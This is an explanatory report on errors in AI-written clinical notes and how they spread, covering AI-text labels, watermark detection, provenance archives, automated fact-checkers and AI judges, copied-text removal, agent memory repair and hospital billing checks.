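One entry can also pass through several AI tools. The first may turn a phone call into text, the second extract the symptoms, and the third fill in a form. HL7 does not yet specify how to record such a chain. Sussdorff's team saves the transcript as a separate item with its own label and provenance entry, so a later reader can check whether a drug name was already wrong in the transcript.

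Labels may become so common that readers ignore them, and each label would also carry less information. In the scribe company's study of AI and physician notes, 31% of AI notes and 20% of physician notes contained hallucinations. If signed notes had the same rates and AI drafted half of them, 25.5% of all notes would contain hallucinations, and seeing a label would raise a reader's estimate of that risk to 31%. If AI drafted 95% of notes, the overall rate would already be about 30.5%, so a label would raise the estimate by only about half a percentage point. A missing label would then be more informative, because it would lower the estimate to 20%, provided that systems labelled AI text reliably.

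### Recognising unlabelled text

When AI-written text is not labeled, readers can rarely identify it by its style. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that people on average do not distinguish AI content from human content reliably better than chance. They did worse with text than with images or voices.

The evidence on whether language models can recognize AI-written text is mixed. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* reports success with the strongest models. In *Represented but misread* (2026), several models rated human-written German texts as more AI-like than AI-written ones. Some of the texts were chat messages cut to 25 words. The texts' vocabulary and style contained usable clues, but the models' answers did not reflect them. Neither study used clinical notes, where templates and standard phrases can make human writing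 look mechanical.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A developer can make AI text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice. In one common design, before choosing each word, the program uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, then slightly favours words from one half. The text reads normally, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured words.

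Ordinary text contains about 50% favoured words by chance. If a text has $T$ words and $g$ of them are favoured, the strength of the evidence for a watermark is

$$z = \frac{g-T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

$z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. If a watermark raises the share of favoured words to 60%, a 1,000-word text has an average $z$ of 6.3, which unmarked text would almost never reach. A 168-word note, the length of the median emergency draft, averages only 2.6, and about one in 200 unmarked notes would score that high by chance.

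Editing weakens the signal further. If the doctor adds 50 words, the average score falls to 2.3. A hospital that flagged every note scoring above 2.3 would miss about half of these edited AI notes and wrongly flag about 11,000 of every million human-written notes. A 25-word passage pasted into another note scores 1.0, and about one in six unmarked passages would score higher.

The 60% is an assumption, and clinical text might not reach it. A model can choose between "began" and "started", but it cannot replace "heparin" or a dose with a word the watermark favours. A stronger preference for favoured words would be easier to detect but would distort the writing more. If a second model rewords the note without adding its own watermark, most of the pattern will disappear.

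Watermarks and metadata labels fail in different situations. A watermark can survive when someone pastes a long passage without its metadata, but heavy editing can destroy it even if the label remains. Neither would mark a false claim that a doctor read in an AI summary and then typed in their own words.

### The Data Purity Standard and Human Vaults

Shih, who warned of clinical model autophagy, proposes a Data Purity Standard to keep AI text from entering training data unnoticed. Every AI-assisted entry would have a digital signature that shows whether anyone has altered the information it protects. The software could add a watermark or provenance metadata automatically, so clinicians would have no extra work when they signed an entry.

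The proposal also calls for "Human Vaults", separate archives with strict access controls. These would hold finished documents that clinicians prepared without generative AI, such as pathology reports, signed discharge summaries and the conclusions of cancer team meetings. A hospital committee would audit the archives, and developers would use them to train and recalibrate medical models.

Shih concedes several drawbacks. Adapting old record systems would be expensive, and different systems might not exchange the signatures properly. Excluding AI-assisted entries would leave less training data. Older human notes contain historical prejudices, so a model that relied on them could worsen inequalities unless the committee checked which patients were missing or misrepresented. Physicians under time pressure could also approve entries without properly checking them.

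If most clinicians adopt scribes, few new documents will enter the vaults, and those will come from clinicians whose patients may not be typical. Shih wants clinical models to be trained only on vault documents, but the experiments on model collapse suggest that this is stricter than necessary. A vault could be valuable as a permanent part of the training data. However, it would not reduce the errors that spread when models are given earlier records as context.

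### Origin is not accuracy

Notes written by people can also be wrong, as the Portland residents' notes showed. The documents Shih would put in a vault should be more reliable than daily notes, but doctors often write discharge summaries from daily notes and can carry over the errors in them. Shih acknowledges that marking a statement's provenance does not show that it is correct.

AI authorship is also a poor predictor of harm. In the hospital experiment by Liu and colleagues, inserted AI summaries did slight harm and AI rewording did no measurable harm, yet both kinds of text would need the same AIAST label. The experiment did not test whether a label would have changed the results.

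A label is more useful for deciding what to check, choosing training data and tracing a faulty model's output than for judging whether a sentence is true. To judge that, a reader needs the evidence behind the sentence. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* describes links from summaries to source notes that are meant to provide this evidence.

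### What labels do to readers

No published experiment appears to have measured whether an AI label changes how many errors clinicians catch in a medical note. The closest evidence comes from schools. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review student work that already had a score of 5 out of 10. The teachers could see which of the five answers were correct, so they could tell that the fair score was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers randomly attributed the wrong score to a colleague or to an AI system.

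When the score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI corrected it less than teachers who thought it came from a colleague. Their own grades were on average 1.59 points away from the fair score, compared with 1.39 for the other group. In the study's regression, the estimated difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the score was too generous, whether teachers thought it came from AI or a colleague made no detectable difference.

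The teachers also rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one, including on ability and fairness. A hospital's doctors could therefore say in a survey that they distrust AI text, yet correct it no more often than a colleague's. Grading with the answers already marked is much simpler than checking a patient's history, so the size of the effect may not be the same for medical records.

Other experiments show a similar gap between opinions and behaviour. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated advice as slightly less reliable if they thought it came from AI, whether from AI alone or from an AI and a human together. But *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that policy messages persuaded people about equally well whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody.

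Labels can have a larger effect on models. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested how 13 models chose between human-written and AI-written literary passages. The models chose the AI passages 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when the AI passages were labelled as human. The effect persisted with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The study tested taste, not factual judgement, but it suggests that a model might discount a clinical statement because of its label alone.

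Discounting statements because AI wrote them could do more harm than good. Suppose 98 of 100 statements labelled as AI-written are true, and a model ignores a random 10% of the 100 because of the label. On average, it will leave out 9.8 true statements and only 0.2 false ones. A label improves accuracy only if it leads the reader to check statements, or to discount the false ones more than the true ones.

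Clinicians may also have a reason to hide their use of AI. Knight, Nakayasu, Wolf and colleagues asked 276 clinicians to rate a fictional physician's clinical skill on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.93 when the physician used no generative AI, 4.99 when the physician used it to verify decisions, and 3.79 when it was the main tool for making them. These ratings concern medical decisions, and colleagues may judge the use of an AI scribe less harshly. But a hospital that relies on doctors to declare their AI use will probably miss some of it, which is a good reason for the software to add the label automatically.

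## How can errors already in a record be detected?

Labeling AI-written sentences helps readers find the ones to check, but readers still need something to check them against. The most convenient source is the rest of the patient's record, which the hospital already has.

### Checking a statement against the record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that makes this comparison automatically. It splits a text, such as a discharge summary's account of a hospital stay, into single claims. It splits the patient's earlier notes the same way and stores the pieces in a searchable database. For each claim, the program retrieves the most relevant pieces (50 in the best versions), along with their dates and note types. A language model then uses this evidence to label the claim supported, not supported or not addressed.

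One AI-written summary stated that a man "was intubated due to worsening septic shock". The notes showed that doctors had put in the breathing tube for a procedure and taken it out soon afterwards, so the program labelled the claim "not supported". The summary also stated that he had arrived vomiting, which the retrieved notes did not mention, so the program labelled that claim "not addressed".

The test used summaries written by AI and by the patients' own doctors for 100 patients in MIMIC-III, the hospital database from several earlier experiments. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that the program agreed with the reference on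 93.2% of statements in the AI-written summaries, while the clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%.

This comparison makes the program look better than it is. The 88.5% is how often individual clinicians agreed with one another, but the program was compared with their combined judgement, which is less erratic. High agreement was also easier to reach because most claims in the AI-written summaries were supported. If 90% of claims are supported, a program that labels every claim as supported will agree with the clinicians' combined judgement 90% of the time.

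The reference is also weakest for the claims that matter most. In the 2025 version of the study, agreement between clinicians fell to about a third for claims from AI-written summaries that at least one clinician had labelled not supported. Part of that drop is automatic, because restricting the comparison to these claims excludes every claim that all three clinicians considered supported.

The program did worse on doctor-written summaries, agreeing with the reference on about 79% of claims even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. Doctors learn things at the bedside that never appear in earlier notes, and the program cannot distinguish these facts from invented ones.

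### When copies count as support

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their program treats the record as true. Suppose an AI tool invents a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes when summarising a letter, and three later documents repeat it. The table shows the result the program would probably give for each document if it checked them as they arrived.

| Document | Earlier mentions of diabetes | Likely label |
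|---|---|---|
| AI summary of the letter | None | Not addressed |
| Clinic note | One | Supported |
| Referral letter | Two | Supported |
| Discharge summary | Three, under three authors' names | Supported |

The program's one good chance to catch the error is when the diagnosis first appears. A genuine new diagnosis would get the same label, so a clinician would still have to investigate. Once somebody files the summary, the record contains the false diagnosis and so appears to support it.

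In the published example, the program accepted that the man had a chronic lung disease because several entries in nurses' and physicians' notes mentioned it. He may well have had the disease, but the program would have given the same convincing explanation if every entry had come from one mistake.

The 93.2% agreement doesn't reduce this concern, because the clinicians, like the program, judged whether the notes supported a claim, not whether it was true. If both labelled the false diabetes diagnosis as supported, this would count as a success in the study.

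The program agreed with clinicians more often when it searched the patient's whole file instead of only the current hospital stay. But a wider search doesn't solve the problem, because it also finds more old errors. Even if clinicians have corrected an error in a newer note, the program can still use the old version as evidence.

### Checking against primary evidence

A check can avoid this circularity if its evidence does not depend on what earlier authors wrote. For example, a laboratory blood sugar result does not depend on how many times the notes mention diabetes.

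*Dossier: fact checking in electronic health records while preserving patient privacy* describes a system that turns a claim into a database query. A language model receives the medical terms in the claim and the layout of the database, but never the patient's records. A doctor can check the answer by looking at the rows the query returns. A query of the drug log for heparin would have returned no rows for the chemotherapy patient, no matter how many notes repeated the plan to give it.

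Not all structured data are primary evidence. A medication list may contain a drug that somebody copied from an old letter, while the log of drugs given records what a nurse administered. A false diagnosis of diabetes can also lead to a real prescription, and a program that treats the prescription as proof of diabetes then confirms the original error. A blood sugar test from before the treatment would be better evidence.

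Laboratory results and drug logs can't show what a patient said about their symptoms, their family's illnesses or an allergy. The best evidence of those statements is often the recording of the visit.

The signed note is a poor substitute for the recording, even when a clinician wrote it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the same team's scribe audit, compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

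In the first collection, 56% of discrepancies were missing facts, and the graders rated about a third as critical. Some notes also recorded tentative diagnoses as definite, including one first given as "i think you've got a little contusion". The standard was strict, since a good short note leaves many things out, but a later checker who has only the note cannot tell which omissions were deliberate.

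If a hospital deletes the recording after the clinician signs the note, a checker can no longer compare the note with what people said. An invented allergy then looks the same as a real one, and the checker will find it much harder to work out whether the scribe misheard, the patient misspoke or an interpreter mistranslated. Keeping the transcript preserves some of this evidence, but the transcript may contain speech-recognition errors. Hospitals have good reasons to delete recordings of private conversations, so any automatic comparison has to run before hospitals delete them.

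### Why AI judges miss omissions

A hospital that still has the transcript can use a second AI model, known as a judge, to look for errors in the note. Fox and colleagues tested this method on 500 pairs of notes, each made up of an accurate note and a copy with one flaw. The flawed copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered statement in the other 202.

The researchers tested eight versions of a judge and measured how often each gave the flawed note a lower score than the accurate one, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 79% to 94% for added or altered statements but only 50% to 63% for omissions. The judge that Fox's team uses in its own work scored 89% for added or altered statements and 52% for omissions.

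In practice, a judge sees one note without an accurate copy beside it. The version that best ranked the pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of notes without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording the instructions, asking the judge eight times, and letting another program optimise the prompt did not produce a usable detector.

Omissions are probably harder for the model to detect than false statements because an omission leaves no words in the note to compare with the transcript. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), describes a similar gap when models rated answers to patients' questions. Five models matched expert ratings about 95% of the time for inappropriate or incorrect content but only 68% of the time for missing content.

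Unlike AI judges, people don't seem to be worse at finding omissions than factual errors. In the experiment with drafted messages, physicians caught the two about equally often, though they missed most of both. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on 147 AI summaries of patients' records, identifying omissions 46 times and hallucinations five times. Their comments are not a full count of errors, but they suggest that AI judges are weakest at finding the problem physicians notice most.

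### Turning a missing fact into a question

Judges did better when they were not asked an open question such as "is anything missing?". Fox and colleagues built a program that first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It grades how serious it would be to omit each fact, then checks whether the note contains that fact, and flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

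This program flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of notes without one. A single AI model, given similar instructions and allowed to reason at greater length, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. The single model was also much cheaper, but it produced only a score. The program named the missing fact, and a clinician can act much faster on "clindamycin allergy missing" than on a score of 9 out of 10.

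Flagging a note for any missing critical fact worked better than flagging it for a low share of facts present. The program checked about 38 facts per note, so one omission lowers that share by less than three percentage points. In a smaller test, the researchers found 7.6% of the notes with omissions when they used the share and 20.6% when they flagged any missing critical fact, with the same number of false alarms.

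Both methods nearly always failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. This happens often, because the accurate notes stated about a third of the facts more than once. If an allergy disappears from the allergy section but remains in the patient's history, the program will find it there and not flag the omission.

Clinicians can also choose the facts to check. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), physicians named three essential facts for each of 30 hospital patients, and ten AI models then voted on whether a summary included them. The vote agreed with a panel of seven physicians slightly better than a single physician did. This method cannot detect the loss of a fact nobody named. The physicians also chose the facts from existing discharge summaries, so a false diagnosis in one could have become an essential fact.

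Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, took a third approach and showed reviewers the source sentences that a summary had probably left out. Their system gives every source sentence one score for importance and another for how likely it is to be missing, and displays the sentence if both are high enough. To set the two thresholds, the researchers measured the share of true omissions that the system failed to display:

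$$L = \frac{\text{true omissions not displayed}}{\text{all true omissions}}$$

If a summary leaves out 20 important sentences and the system displays 18 of them, $L$ is 10%. The researchers chose thresholds that should keep the average $L$ below 15% on similar documents, with 95% confidence. Another AI model decided which omissions counted, so the guarantee applies only to omissions as that model defined them.

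The system found 89% to 92% of omissions across five kinds of documents, but to do so it displayed 26% to 72% of the source sentences. For one set of long hospital records, a reviewer would have had to read about 236 of 359 sentences per patient.

In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, the share of omissions covered rose from 50.4% to 79.0% without making the reviews longer. The share that clinicians themselves detected rose only to 60.3%, so they apparently overlooked many of the sentences they were shown. The system also treats the source notes as correct, so if a summary rightly leaves out a false diagnosis, the system may display that diagnosis as an important omission.

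### How rare errors produce false alarms

A checker can be accurate and still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Let $p$ be the share of statements that are false, $s$ the share of false statements that the checker flags, and $f$ the share of true statements that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose that 1.47% of sentences contain a fabrication, the rate doctors found in the largest sentence-by-sentence study of AI notes. If a checker flags 90% of these sentences and 5% of the true ones, only 21% of its flags will be correct. A doctor with 20 notes a day, each 25 sentences long, would get about 31 flags a day, about 25 of them false alarms. Reducing the share of true sentences the checker flags from 5% to 1% would cut the false alarms to about five a day.

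As scribes improve, a larger share of the flags will be false. If 18% of notes have an omission, as physicians found in the Davis pilot, the cheaper of Fox's two methods would correctly flag about 66 of every 1,000 notes and wrongly flag about 51. If only 2% of notes had an omission, the same method would correctly flag about seven and wrongly flag about 61. Doctors who see about nine false flags for every correct one may well stop reading the flags.

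False-alarm rates can also rise outside the test. The cheaper method flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10, which worked on the researchers' edited notes. But the same threshold would have flagged 44% of the real scribe notes in which the earlier audit found no error. A hospital would have to set a new threshold using its own notes.

Some false alarms come from a definition of error that is too literal. A judge that rejects anything not explicitly stated in the transcript may reject "metformin" when the patient said "Glucophage", a brand name for the same drug. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a strict judge flagged 35.2% of claims on average, a lenient judge flagged 9.1%, and human reviewers flagged 10.4%. Even if the strict judge caught everything the reviewers did, about 70% of its flags would have been false alarms by the reviewers'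 standard. The lenient judge's average was close to the reviewers', but it may have flagged different claims.

### Comparing notes over time

Comparing successive notes can show when a claim entered the record. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2017) describes an early program that learned which word pairs appeared in a patient's previous notes and marked a sentence as new if its word pairs were unusual. The program found 87% of the sentences with new information, but only 62% of the sentences it marked were new. Adding a measure of similarity in meaning hardly changed the results. A program like this could flag a diagnosis when it first appears, so that it can be checked against primary evidence before later notes copy it and seem to support it.

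Newer software also removes repeated text before a language model reads the record. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, called TRACE. The study's hospital database lists which templates and earlier notes an author drew on, but not which words came from each, so TRACE compares the finished note with those sources to find matching passages of at least 50 characters. It deletes template text and keeps only the first instance of a copied passage.

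If a hospital has no such data, TRACE checks only for repetition. It treats a passage as a template if it appears in the notes of more than five patients, and as a copy if it appears more than once in one patient's notes.

TRACE, which is designed to find and remove copied text, cut 47.3% of the text from the records of 1,000 randomly chosen patients. Language models extracted medical facts from the shortened records about as accurately as from the originals. The researchers did not measure how accurately TRACE identifies copied text, because they had no reliable reference to check its results against.

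TRACE could reduce the harm from copied errors without detecting any. A false diagnosis pasted into ten notes would appear once, so a model would be less likely to mistake repetition for confirmation. If a later note corrected the diagnosis, the model would see the correction alongside one false statement instead of ten. An old examination would also appear only under its original date. In the motorcyclist's case, the surgical notes would have shown a normal examination on the first day and none on the following days.

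The one instance of copied text that TRACE keeps may be the original error. TRACE also matches text by its wording, so three AI paraphrases of a false diagnosis would all remain. A short error, such as a stray "PE", falls below the 50-character minimum unless the text around it was copied too. If a doctor repeats an examination, gets the same result and pastes the old sentence, TRACE will delete the evidence of the second examination.

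AI-written text also makes it harder to use repetition to detect errors. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) found that most of the repetition in one AI-generated collection came from software that pasted the full source text into every item it extracted, which developers could remove without losing information. The rest came from the model writing the same text for different records. If an AI scribe uses the same sentence to describe a normal examination for six patients, TRACE's repetition rule would treat it as a template and delete it from all six records, even if the doctor did examine some of them.

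### Contradictions and diagnoses without a source

Contradictions can reveal an error without any outside evidence. Genovese and colleagues describe an experiment in which an older language model, Llama-2-70B, searched single notes for contradictions. It agreed perfectly with human reviewers about contradictions in the patient's sex and fairly well about age, but poorly about body parts (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

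Contradictions between notes are harder to interpret, because patients change. A man who could move his legs on Monday may be unable to on Wednesday, and both notes can be correct. Contradictions between notes from the same day by different authors are more informative. Comparing the nurses' and surgeons' notes on the motorcyclist could have revealed a discrepancy on day 9, when only the nurse recorded that he couldn't move his legs. But comparing notes can't detect an error that every later author has copied, because the notes will agree.

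A program could then follow a diagnosis back to its earliest mention and search for a test result, a specialist's letter or a treatment from around that time. The data that TRACE uses already link copied notes to their sources. To find reworded mentions, the program would need to search by meaning, as VeriFact does. For the misread "PE", such a search would have led to a ten-year-old note with no scan and no blood thinners.

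A diagnosis without a source may still be correct. Another hospital may have made it, or the evidence may be in a paper file. The search can only show that many mentions depend on one unsupported entry.

### Detecting machine-written text

A hospital could also look for AI-written passages and check those first. *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* compared notes written by physicians and language models on identical psychiatric cases. The models wrote more sentences, repeated themselves more and used a less varied vocabulary. A detector could use these differences, but they are averages across groups of notes and do not show how accurately a detector would classify a single note.

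Detectors of AI-written text are likely to raise many false alarms on clinical notes, because clinicians copy much of their text or insert it from templates. A detector that treats repetition as a sign of AI could flag notes written years before language models existed.

Detecting AI-written text would be a poor way to find errors, even with a perfect detector. Suppose a hospital has 500 AI notes and 500 physician notes, with the hallucination rates of 31% and 20% from the scribe company's comparison. The detector would flag all 500 AI notes, of which 155 contain a hallucination, and miss the 100 physician notes that contain one. By checking the flagged notes, the hospital would find 61% of the notes with hallucinations, compared with about 50% by checking a random half of all the notes.

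### Patients as a check on the record

Patients can detect errors because their knowledge of themselves does not depend on the record. If the hospital has deleted the recording of a visit, only the patient and the clinician may remember what the patient said. Patients can also notice omissions, such as a symptom they described that is missing from the note.

The stories patients told Healthwatch cannot be used to estimate what share of errors patients find. To measure that share, researchers would first have to identify the errors in a set of notes and then count how many the patients reported.

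The share of errors that patients report depends on how many patients open their notes, how many errors they notice, and how many of those they report. Hypothetically, if half of patients open their notes, notice 40% of the errors in them, and report half of those, then patients would report 10% of all errors. Even when readers are attentive, patients will report few errors if most of them never see the note or feel unable to challenge it.

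A patient has more chances to report an error that stays in the record. If they had an independent 10% chance of reporting it at each of ten visits, the chance that they would report it at least once would be about 65%. The real figure would probably be lower, because someone who never reads their notes is likely to miss the error at every visit. Young children and confused patients, such as the motorcyclist, cannot check their own notes.

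Patients can also flag correct entries as errors, because they may never have heard about a finding or may know a disease by another name. Their statements are therefore evidence to weigh against test results.

Patients can answer a direct question more easily than they can read through a long record. The man with the misread "PE" could correct the error as soon as he heard why the doctor wanted a scan. A program that finds diagnoses without a source could suggest such questions before an appointment.

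## How can the spread be stopped and a copied error be removed?

A patient who spots a false diagnosis still needs someone to remove it, and by then it may be in several places. Suppose a man in a US hospital with pneumonia tells his doctor that his brother has type 2 diabetes, and an AI scribe records that the man himself has it. The doctor could delete the error from the draft in seconds. Once she signs the note, a summarising tool may repeat the diagnosis, a coder may add it to the bill, and the hospital may send it to the man's family doctor and insurer.

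Smith and Judeh compare several points where a hospital could intervene. The doctor who saw the patient can correct a note most efficiently, but checking takes time from patient care, and she cannot catch changes that other tools make later. Changing a tool's instructions or template can prevent an error the tool makes repeatedly, but won't undo the error's effects on individual patients' records. A later audit can find rare or gradual problems, but by then the record or bill may be hard to correct.

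### Before the doctor signs

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the person using an AI scribe responsible for the accuracy of what enters the record. They must check every output soon enough for "a meaningful review" and correct any mistakes before filing it. If the scribe has translated the consultation, someone who understands the language may also need to check the output.

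This takes only the clinician's time, but the physicians who reviewed drafted messages missed two thirds of the errors even though they were free to correct them. Software could make the check easier by playing the few seconds of the recording that each new diagnosis is based on, so the man's doctor would hear the words "my brother".

NHS England allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript after a clinician has signed off the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The best evidence for checking the note may therefore be deleted just as the note starts to circulate. Organisations must pause deletion if a patient asks for a copy or has the use of disputed data restricted, but most patients discover an error by reading the note, and by then the recording may be gone. A hospital could keep recordings until patients have had a few weeks to read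 their notes, but this would mean storing private conversations for longer.

### Before another model reads the note

A summary of existing notes contains no new observations, so a hospital can keep it out of later models' context without losing any evidence. This stops the number of copies from growing. Suppose the false diabetes is in one note, and a model has an independent 24.6% chance of repeating each mention it reads. That was the rate for related diseases in the hospital experiment by Liu and colleagues. If each new summary also draws on all earlier summaries, the fifth summary has about a 45% chance of containing the error. If the model reads only the original notes, the chance stays at 24.6%.

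The chains of human summaries support this design, and so does the hospital experiment, although inserted AI summaries did only slight harm there. Reading all the original notes takes more computing, and excluding summaries depends on reliable labels. A doctor who corrects an error in a summary also has to correct the underlying note, because a correction made only in the summary won't reach the next model.

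A hospital can't exclude all AI-written text in this way. A signed scribe note may be the only account of a visit, and leaving it out would create an omission. The false diabetes entry was in a scribe note, so it would still reach the next model.

Having the tool write from primary evidence would offer more protection. Before listing diabetes, it would look for blood sugar results instead of earlier mentions of the disease. The agent-memory experiment with false image descriptions offers some support for this, though from only 12 cases. Designers would have to decide what evidence is enough for each diagnosis.

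Preserving dates and uncertainty helps with statements that were reasonable when they were written. If the doctor had written "possible diabetes, awaiting blood test", the software could store the date and the word "possible" in separate fields that are copied with the diagnosis. But a false possibility can still spread even when it is labeled as uncertain, as the hospital experiment showed. Someone has to resolve each open question later, or the record will fill up with old possibilities.

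### Linking statements to their sources

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, tested links of this kind in the memory of AI agents. The agents learned short lessons from earlier attempts at simulated household tasks, science experiments, customer service and other work. They knew whether an attempt had succeeded but not which action had made the difference, so some lessons were wrong. One agent learned that a task was finished once an object was beside a lit lamp. The log of the original attempt contradicted this, but the agent saw only the lesson, followed it and failed a task it could do without any memory.

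In the system Lee and colleagues built, WikiTrace, each lesson links to an explanation of why the attempt succeeded or failed, and to the complete log. The prompt asks the agent to open these sources if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt. To measure harm from memory, the researchers calculated

$$\text{regression} = P(\text{agent fails with memory} \mid \text{agent usually succeeds without it})$$

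The regression rate was 6.5% when agents had only the lessons and 4.5% when they also had the links. Some of these failures were due to chance, because agents that repeated the tasks without memory failed 9.7% of those they had usually solved. The links also raised the average score from 87.0 to 90.2 out of 100 but made each task about 17% more expensive. Another AI model examined failures on tasks that the agents had always solved without memory, and attributed 26 to wrong or inapplicable lessons when agents had only the lessons and 13 when they also had the links.

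It is unclear how much of the improvement came from reading the sources. In the three simulated game worlds where the researchers examined this, agents with links also did better in runs where they opened no source. They reported using fewer lessons in those runs, so the instruction to check may have made them more selective. When they opened a source, it changed their plan 43% of the time.

This design would probably help less with medical records, because a clinical note is someone's account of what happened, while an agent's log shows exactly what the agent did. If a summary links the man's diabetes to the signed note, his next doctor will find the false diagnosis with a colleague's signature under it. The link must continue to the recording or a blood test, and if the hospital has deleted the recording, it ends at the note. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a link lets someone check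 a statement but doesn't verify it. They also gave the agents every lesson at the start of each task, which would be difficult with a large record.

### Repairing the memory and the conversation

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what to repair once an error has started to spread. They built 144 conversations between a simulated user and an assistant that stored memories. They inserted a false statement into the assistant's third answer and followed its effects for 12 more turns.

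The error could spread if the assistant saved it in memory, which would be like adding diabetes to the man's problem list in a hospital. It could also spread if the user believed it and based the next question on it, much as a doctor might refer the man to a specialist and ask how to manage his diabetes.

The error soon appeared in fewer ordinary answers. With one of the two models, the inserted statement raised the share of these answers containing the error by 58 percentage points in the next turn, but by only 4 points after 12 turns. The error lasted longer in memory, where a direct question could still elicit it. A new summary that doesn't mention diabetes is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis has been removed from the record.

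Xiao and colleagues then repaired the conversations three turns after the error, using the same model. They restored the stored memory, the recent conversation or both. The table shows how much more often the model then gave the error in answer to direct questions than it did in conversations that had never contained it.

| Repair | Excess answers containing the error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 percentage points | – |
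| Conversation only | 12.9 | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 | 98.3% |

The 98.3% was to be expected, because the researchers had run each conversation with and without the error and so had a clean version to restore. Restoring both parts put the assistant almost exactly where it would have been without the error. A hospital has no clean version of the man's record, and restoring a backup from before the error would also erase every correct entry made since.

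Repairing the memory helped more than repairing the conversation, but neither was enough alone. For the man's doctor, this suggests removing diabetes from the problem list and also cancelling anything already under way because of it, such as a referral, a diabetic diet order or a screening appointment.

The size of the effect may not carry over to medical records. Xiao and colleagues tested the repair on one small model, with no medical material and a memory that the assistant rewrote after every turn, which gave errors a chance to fade. When they tried a memory that kept each exchange as a separate entry, the error persisted at a high level. Medical records are more like this second kind of memory, but they did not test repairs on it.

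### Before the diagnosis becomes a billing code

After a patient leaves a US hospital, coders turn the record into diagnosis codes that affect how much the hospital is paid. Smith and Judeh propose a check after coding but before the hospital submits the bill. By then, reviewers can see the combined effects of the scribe, the summarising tool and any coding software, and can often still consult the original evidence. A reviewer who finds a diabetes code but no abnormal blood sugar or diabetes drug could ask the doctor to clarify the diagnosis.

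The check is part of a wider system of oversight, which Smith and Judeh call a "prebill control plane". It has five parts:

- A group led by physicians decides where the hospital may use AI tools, what evidence a diagnosis needs and when to stop using a tool.
- Reviewers can see the source of each AI-written statement, especially diagnoses and descriptions of severity.
- The hospital records and reviews changes to models, prompts and templates, because any of these can change what a tool writes.
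- Staff regularly check a sample of records for unsupported, missing and copied statements, and act if errors exceed a set limit.
- The hospital keeps AI drafts, clinicians' edits and sign-offs, so that it can later work out how a statement got into the record.

For the fourth part, Smith and Judeh define an unsupported-statement rate:

$$\frac{\text{unsupported statements}}{\text{supported statements}+\text{unsupported statements}}$$

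The error rate excludes statements that reviewers cannot decide on, which are reported separately. If reviewers find 171 of 200 statements supported, 9 unsupported and 20 undecidable, the error rate is 9 out of 180, or 5%. If all 20 undecidable statements were false, it would be 29 out of 200, or 14.5%. Reviewers would also have to avoid counting copied notes as support.

The hospital would also test its reviewers from time to time on standard cases, with and without AI help, to see whether they were losing the ability to find errors on their own.

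Smith and Judeh suggest starting with one tool in one high-risk area. If the check works, reviewers should at first send doctors a larger number of justified requests for clarification, and auditors should later find fewer errors in bills already sent. The second measure is more convincing, since requests could rise simply because the hospital has hired people to make them. If neither measure improves, Smith and Judeh would direct the effort elsewhere.

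Smith and Judeh call the proposal conceptual and consider it a poor fit for simple, predictable cases. Nobody has yet shown that it makes records more accurate or patients safer. It would need trained reviewers, whom smaller hospitals may lack, and could delay bills. There may also be a commercial interest, because one of the paper's two listed affiliations is a company, Accuity Delivery Systems, and the proposal includes contracted review services among those that might share the work and its cost.

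The check also comes late. It could keep diabetes off the man's bill, but by then his discharge summary may already have reached his family doctor. Reviewers who prepare bills may pay less attention to errors that don't affect payment, such as a wrongly recorded allergy.

### Why a correction can leave the error in place

If the man later reads the diagnosis in his record, US rules let him ask the hospital to change it. The hospital may require a written request with a reason. It has 60 days to act and can extend this once by up to 30 days. These rules are in *Amendment of protected health information* (2020), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations that eCFR's *Title 45* (2026) still listed in June 2026.

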